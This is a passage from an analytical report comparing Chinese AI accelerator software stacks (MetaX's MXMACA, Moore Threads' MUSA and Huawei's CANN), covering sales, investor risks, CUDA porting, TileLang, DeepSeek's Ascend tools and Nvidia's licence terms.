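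The choice of operating system is also narrow on ARM processors, such as Huawei's Kunpeng server processors. Kunpeng's *User Guide* explains how to run vLLM on eight C500s and lists only two operating systems that MetaX supports on ARM, both versions of the Chinese system Kylin. Kunpeng's *Inference Test with MX C500 Passthrough on cVM* uses openEuler instead, so the list may be out of date or apply only to some set-ups. Huawei documents the C500 even though its own Ascend chips compete with MetaX's.

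The vLLM-MetaX repository offers some further evidence of activity. GitHub numbers problem reports and proposed changes in a single series, which had reached at least 257 by mid-May 2026, eleven months after the project began. About 145 of those came after mid-November, so activity was not dying down. The numbers don't separate MetaX's staff from volunteers, however, and bug fixes by employees are little evidence of how customers feel. The maintainers also list vLLM meetups they hosted in Shanghai and Beijing in 2025, which shows that MetaX is trying to win over developers.

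MetaX reports more than 500 public documents and manuals, and says that all nine universities in the C9 League, a group of leading Chinese universities, use MXMACA in teaching. It also says its number of registered users keeps growing, but doesn't give the number. MetaX counted more than 110 million network API calls between February 2025, when it opened its developer community, and 28 July 2026. That is about 208,000 a day, but MetaX doesn't define a call, and automated programs can make thousands of them. The teaching could matter more in the long run, since much of today's CUDA lock-in comes from what engineers learned as students. It is unclear how many students take these courses.

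### Sales and clusters

The evidence from MetaX's sales is much stronger than the public testimony from developers. By the end of 2025, MetaX had sold more than 55,000 GPUs and had chips in more than ten computing clusters, according to its annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要*. Its revenue rose from 743 million yuan in 2024 to 1.64 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 1.32 billion yuan, 45% more than a year earlier. The C600, which was still in development at the time of the prospectus, went into mass production in May 2026.

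On 16 September 2026, MetaX and the computing company 魔形智能 (Moxing Zhineng) announced that a cluster of 10,000 MetaX cards was in production use. 魔形智能 uses it to run AI models and sell their output. The cluster equals nearly a fifth of all the GPUs MetaX had sold by the end of 2025. In its annual report, MetaX had said it was still working towards clusters of this size. The two companies didn't say which chip the cluster uses, how busy it is or how its cost compares with that of Nvidia hardware.

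MetaX reports that a cluster of about 1,000 cards trained a model with 128 billion parameters for more than 14 days without a fault. It also reports an MFU of 60% to 80%, compared with the 23.4% that the SpikingBrain team measured on a much smaller job. MetaX doesn't give its formula or name the customer. An MFU that high would be exceptional even on Nvidia hardware, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

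MetaX also reported a net profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of 2026. *MetaX posts first-half profit while China's AI GPU rivals split* (2026), by Levi Li of the Taiwanese news service DIGITIMES, called it the company's first half-year profit since listing. The profit came from an 887 million yuan gain in the value of MetaX's financial investments, not from selling chips, and the company itself describes this source of income as unsustainable. Without such one-off items, it lost 49 million yuan, compared with 202 million a year earlier.

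Strong sales show that MXMACA is good enough for paying customers, since an operator would be unlikely to keep 10,000 cards in production if the software constantly failed. But sales don't show that developers prefer it.

Many customers can't freely choose Nvidia. MetaX lists US export controls and China's push for self-reliance among the causes of what it calls a golden period for Chinese AI chip companies. The C600 has passed a national security and reliability assessment, which probably helps MetaX sell it to state-linked buyers, regardless of what their programmers think of the software.

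The people who buy the chips often don't program them. Data-centre operators and telecoms companies choose the hardware, and their customers may only send text to a model and receive an answer. Someone who uses 魔形智能's service this way never works with MXMACA and may not know that a MetaX chip is involved. Cases where developers chose MetaX even though they could get Nvidia GPUs at a similar price would be better evidence of preference, but there is no good public record of them.

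### The risks MetaX reports to investors

MetaX is more cautious in its risk disclosures to investors. In the half-year report, it repeats the prospectus's warning about users' habits and technical standards. It expects the market to open up only gradually and says Chinese GPU makers have to spend heavily on research, marketing and building an ecosystem.

MetaX also warns that customers in important industries strictly test its products and spend time adapting software before they buy. This delays revenue. MetaX's claim of easy migration can still be true, because a bank or power company has to test its whole system on the new chips even if the code compiles on the first day. But the warning suggests that compatibility has removed only part of the work of switching.

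MetaX also lists competition as a risk. Nvidia and AMD have far more money and staff, and more Chinese companies are entering the market. If its products and software fall behind what customers need, MetaX expects weaker sales, lower margins and possibly a long wait for lasting profits.

MetaX doesn't list its dependence on CUDA as a separate risk, although it has to spend engineering time following each change that its customers adopt.

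## How MXMACA compares with Huawei's CANN and Moore Threads' MUSA

Several Chinese chip companies, including MetaX, have had to decide how closely to follow CUDA. Like MetaX's MXMACA, Moore Threads' MUSA platform copies a large part of CUDA's interface. Moore Threads is a Beijing GPU company founded by Zhang Jianzhong, who used to run Nvidia's China business. Huawei's Ascend chips are neural processing units (NPUs), designed specifically for AI, and their software stack, CANN, instead has its own interface and its own language for writing kernels.

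| | MXMACA | MUSA | CANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | GPUs | GPUs, for AI and graphics | NPUs with separate matrix and vector cores |
| Existing CUDA kernels | Recompile with cu-bridge | Convert with Musify, or compile in wrapper mode | Rewrite |
| Device name in PyTorch | `cuda` | `musa`, or `cuda` with an adapter | `npu`, or `cuda` with an adapter |
| Public source code | Framework ports and plug-ins | Framework ports; more promised | Most of the stack |
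| Scale | Cluster of 10,000 cards | Cluster of about 10,000 GPUs | One order for at least 160,000 chips |
| Reported difficulties | Package conflicts, lag behind vLLM | Few detailed reports | Patches, device faults, slow irregular operators |

### The same PyTorch program on each chip

A PyTorch user notices surprisingly little of this. Take a program that creates a list of a thousand ones and adds it to itself:

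```
import torch
x = torch.ones(1000, device="cuda")
y = x + x
```

A PyTorch script written for CUDA runs unchanged on a C500 with MetaX's build of PyTorch. On a Moore Threads GPU, the user installs the company's PyTorch extension, torch_musa, imports it at the top of the script and writes `device="musa"`. *MusaCoder* (2026), a paper on a language model that writes MUSA kernels, describes making the same kind of change to a whole benchmark by replacing `.cuda()` with `.musa()`.

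That is easy in three lines, but `cuda` may appear in hundreds of places in a large project, some of them in packages its developers didn't write. Moore Threads therefore offers torchada, an adapter that the user imports once. It redirects PyTorch's CUDA calls to MUSA while the script runs, so the rest of the code can keep the name `cuda`.

On Ascend, the user imports torch_npu and writes `device="npu"`. This extension matches PyTorch's operations with kernels from CANN's library, as Yu (2026) explains in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. Huawei's counterpart to torchada, a module called `transfer_to_npu`, lets most scripts keep their CUDA names. People who use only PyTorch's standard operations need to do little extra work on any of the three platforms. The platforms start to differ when a project contains its own CUDA kernels.

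### How MUSA takes in CUDA code

Musify converts source code by replacing CUDA names in the text with MUSA names, so `cudaMalloc` becomes `musaMalloc`. In the guide *Musify工具的安装和使用*, the developer converts two CUDA files from a small matrix program, compiles the result and runs it on a Moore Threads GPU. Musify can also convert MUSA code back to CUDA.

Converting the source creates a second version, and someone has to repeat the conversion whenever the CUDA original changes. Replacing names also can't fix a kernel that depends on a peculiarity of Nvidia's hardware. MetaX's cu-bridge avoids the need for a second version by leaving the developer's files unchanged.

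Moore Threads' compiler, mcc, has a similar option. The *MCC User Manual* describes a wrapper mode that accepts CUDA calls such as `cudaMemcpy` without conversion and links the program to a library named `libcuda2musa`. The manual covers an older version of the software and lists it as compatible with CUDA 11.4, which Nvidia released in 2021. MUSA has since reached version 5.0 and probably supports more.

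Packages such as FlashAttention need a different solution because they are tuned closely to Nvidia's chips. Moore Threads writes its own kernels for these packages but keeps the original interfaces. It supplies the kernels through its MATE operator library and a set of wrapper packages. For example, a program that uses FlashAttention-3 imports a module called `flash_attn_interface`. With the wrapper installed, the same import gives the program access to Moore Threads' kernels.

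Moore Threads' *Wrappers* lists six such packages, including versions of FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, two libraries from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. One wrapper keeps the name `fmha_sm100`, although SM100 is Nvidia's label for one of its chip generations. The wrappers may not cover everything in the originals. The one for SageAttention supports only dense attention. As with MetaX's mcoplib, users depend on the chipmaker to keep writing and updating these kernels.

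### Why Ascend needs different kernels

Ascend chips up to the 910C don't have the parallel threads that CUDA kernels are written for. They do matrix multiplications on "cube" cores and most other arithmetic on vector cores, where one instruction processes many numbers at once. The vector unit can handle 128 values per cycle, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026).

Huawei's kernel language, Ascend C, builds on C++ and follows this design. To add two lists, the programmer divides them into blocks that fit into a core's small on-chip buffer, copies in one block from each list, adds the blocks and copies the result out. The programmer doesn't give each pair of numbers a thread.

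To make this fast, the programmer must also set up queues so that the next block arrives while the core processes the current one, and add synchronisation so that no step starts too early. *AgenticCANN* (2026) contrasts this with CUDA, where the hardware and the thread model handle more of this work. An Ascend operator also needs a second program, which runs on the CPU and decides how to divide the data, as Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026) of Huawei point out in *CANNBot-CAKE*.

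Attention is harder still because it alternates between matrix multiplications and other steps, such as softmax. On an Nvidia GPU, one block of threads can do both kinds of work. On the 910B and 910C, cube and vector cores can exchange data only through main memory or the L2 cache, according to tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend*, so the programmer has to plan each transfer. A tool like Musify can't handle this difference because CUDA names often have no Ascend equivalent, so someone has to work out again how to divide the operator.

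The newer Ascend 950 works more like an Nvidia GPU. Each of its vector cores can run up to 2,048 threads in groups of 32, the same size Nvidia uses, and threads in a group can exchange values directly. Kernels that look up scattered data should therefore be much easier to move from CUDA.

But Pan, Gao and colleagues' system uses these threads only for operators with irregular memory access. It still uses vector instructions for other operators, and the cube cores work much as they did on the 910B. The matrix and attention kernels that take up most of a language model's running time will mostly still need versions written for Ascend.

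### What users report

Irregular memory access is a weakness of the older chips. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs and profiled the kernels for *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). Matrix multiplications kept the cube cores more than 90% busy. But in sparse attention, which relates each token to a selected few earlier ones, the vector units were computing about 9.5% of the time. The chip spent the rest mostly moving data and calculating addresses.

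The team reached an MFU of 11.67% with the published training recipe. It then raised MFU to 34.22% by reorganising how the job was split across the chips, moving some work between processors and rewriting important kernels. Ascend can train a very large model at a respectable efficiency, but the ready-made software delivered only about a third of that efficiency.

Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had more trouble. He ran two DeepSeek-V4-Flash models on a server with 16 Ascend 910s and calls such a migration "far from a recompile". He had to make twelve patches to the vLLM plug-in for Ascend and turn off several features meant to increase speed. One bug silently corrupted the model's output. The chips also failed intermittently under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One model's throughput peaked at about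 four simultaneous request streams and fell as more were added.

Both models eventually ran correctly. Yu chose unusually demanding workloads and expects later releases to fix several of the bugs. Most of his patches were for combinations of features that the plug-in's developers hadn't tested, such as image input on a model split into stages. MetaX also relies on a vLLM plug-in, so its customers could have similar problems. His experience is therefore only partly evidence of how hard it is to leave CUDA.

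Outsiders have published much less about MUSA. In December 2025, Xu's *Moore Threads unveils next-generation GPU architecture in first post-IPO appearance* cited a partner of Moore Threads who said that Chinese GPUs trailed the leading products by one to two generations in performance and software maturity, but were already cost-effective for many inference jobs. On a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs, Moore Threads reported training efficiencies of 60% for dense models and 40% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Like MetaX's MFU claims, these figures need outside confirmation.

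Huawei works on a larger scale than MetaX or Moore Threads. DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for $2.56 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*. That is nearly three times the number of chips MetaX had sold by the end of 2025. DeepSeek intends to use them mainly for running models and still does most of its training on Nvidia hardware.

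### Open source and the DeepSeek tools

Huawei announced on 5 August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. In September it set the end of the year as its deadline, but it promised only open interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set. Huawei now publishes CANN code on the Chinese site GitCode. MetaX and Moore Threads publish framework ports, but the core of their compilers and drivers appears to be closed. Zhang said in December 2025 that Moore Threads would gradually open core components of MUSA.

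Open code is useful only if people outside the company build on it, and DeepSeek has started to. On 30 September 2026 it released programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei, as reported in Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). Each has a counterpart that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia hardware. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, describes five libraries:

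- DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication
- DeepEP for communication between chips
- TileKernels for routine vector and memory operations
- FlashMLA for sparse attention
- DeepSelect for picking out data

DeepSeek released the libraries along with an Ascend version of TileLang, the language in which it writes most of its kernels. It says the libraries come close to the hardware's limits in several important tests, but the announcement gives no figures. The tools build on CANN, as Uko (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, so they don't make developers independent of Huawei's software.

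### TileLang as a way around CUDA

TileLang is an open-source language with a Python-like syntax, built on the open-source compiler project Apache TVM. A team at Peking University started it, and DeepSeek used it for most of the operators in training its V4 models. Like Triton, it has the programmer work with blocks of data, or tiles. It gives the programmer more control than Triton by exposing the different memories and the overlap between loading and computing, which Triton handles largely on its own (Apache TVM, 2026).

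*TileLang* (2025) describes a programming language that separates what happens to the data from how the chip schedules it. Operations such as `T.copy` and `T.gemm` (matrix multiplication) specify what happens to the data, and other commands adjust the scheduling. The compiler then generates code for a particular chip. To support a new chip, its maker mainly has to write the part of the compiler that produces the chip's instructions.

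The core of a vector addition for Ascend, simplified from AscendNPU IR's *TileLang Integration*, looks like this:

```
T.copy(A[start], a)      # main memory to on-chip buffer
T.copy(B[start], b)
T.npuir_add(a, b, c)     # add two whole blocks
T.copy(c, C[start])      # back to main memory
```

None of this mentions CUDA, and DeepSeek's version translates it to Ascend C so the programmer doesn't have to. But 雷峰网 overstates the portability when it says one set of code can run on every chip, because `npuir_add` exists only for Ascend. A GPU version would use `T.Parallel` to spread the additions over threads. Another Ascend version of TileLang now also accepts `T.Parallel` and turns it into vector instructions, though its programmers still have to deal with Ascend-specific buffers. DeepSeek claims only that each TileLang operator it uses in training has a corresponding fast implementation on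 Ascend, which could well be written separately.

TileLang announced a preview for Ascend in its PyPI release notes in September 2025, so Ascend support isn't entirely new. DeepSeek, a leading AI company, has contributed a version matched to its own training operators.

tile-ai, the group that maintains TileLang, has public ports for MetaX (`tilelang-metax`), Moore Threads and Hygon chips. 雷峰网 classes all three as ecosystem projects, a step below the official support for the Ascend 950. MetaX's GPUs are much more like Nvidia's than Ascend chips are, so kernels written for Nvidia should need fewer changes to run on MetaX's GPUs than on Ascend chips. There seem to be no published measurements of how fast these kernels run on MetaX's GPUs.

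### Nvidia's licence

Chipmakers that copy CUDA's interface also have to consider Nvidia's licence. Since 2021 its terms have barred users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling output of the CUDA toolkit "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Few people noticed until March 2024, when a software engineer found the clause in the toolkit's files. Several reports then suggested that Nvidia had banned CUDA compatibility in general, and named Moore Threads among the companies at risk. Moore Threads replied within days that the clause didn't affect MUSA or Musify and that developers could use both without worry.

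The clause's wording seems to support Moore Threads. It concerns the output of Nvidia's compiler, such as PTX or machine code. A developer who recompiles their own source code with MetaX's or Moore Threads' compiler doesn't use that output, and PTX that a programmer wrote by hand isn't compiler output either. A tool that translated programs already compiled for Nvidia chips to run on another chip would be at much greater risk.

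In *China's Moore Threads polishes homegrown CUDA alternative*, Tom's Hardware guessed that Musify does something similar by translating PTX while a program runs. The Musify guide contradicts this, since it shows a tool that converts source files.

The clause leaves some legal questions open. Nvidia's libraries and header files have their own conditions, and whether a rival may copy an interface depends on copyright law. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of part of the Java interface was fair use, but the ruling depended on the facts of that case and doesn't bind Chinese courts.

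### Compatibility or a separate stack

The best argument for compatibility is that customers can test a new chip with their existing CUDA code. That makes them far more likely to consider buying it, and gives the chipmaker early revenue and bug reports that it can use to improve its own software.

Critics object that Nvidia still decides what everyone else has to copy, as CUDA Tile shows. In an extreme case, Moore Threads maintains a wrapper, `fmha_sm100`, named after Nvidia's hardware.

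Supporters can reply that a chipmaker needs to support only the parts of CUDA that customers use, and that most customers reach those through PyTorch or vLLM. This is a good answer for established models, but a weaker one when an important new model comes with kernels written for Nvidia's latest chip.

A software stack separate from CUDA gives the chip designer more freedom. Huawei could divide its chip into cube and vector cores because it didn't have to run CUDA kernels on them. DeepSeek also argues for moving away from CUDA's way of programming. According to 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek thinks an independent software ecosystem first needs a general high-level language that is easy to use and still reaches the hardware's performance limits.

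Moving to Ascend requires a lot of rewriting. To train on it, DeepSeek has to replace every call to Nvidia's matrix and communication libraries and check its own kernels again, and 雷峰网 warns that one mistake in the communication code can ruin a training run without any error message. Smaller customers may lack the resources for this. Code in Ascend C also runs only on Huawei's chips, so customers who leave Nvidia become dependent on Huawei instead. Many Chinese buyers will prefer a domestic supplier, but US export controls also limit how many chips Huawei can make.

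AI is making the rewriting easier. Language models used to be very bad at writing Ascend C, probably because little Ascend C code is public. In earlier tests cited by Pan, Gao and colleagues, at most 2.1% of the models' first attempts worked, compared with 44% to 53% for CUDA. The models in Du and colleagues' experiment did far better with MACA, but they had CUDA originals to work from and more than one attempt.

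Pan, Gao and colleagues gave existing models reference material on Ascend and let the models test and repair the code they wrote. On 53 operators for the Ascend 950PR, the best results passed all 1,060 standard test cases and 4,167 of 4,240 hidden ones. If rewriting becomes this easy, compatibility becomes less of an advantage, and Huawei gains the most because it has the most to rewrite. But these tests cover single operators, so passing them wouldn't have prevented many of Yu's problems, which appeared only when he combined several features in a complete model.
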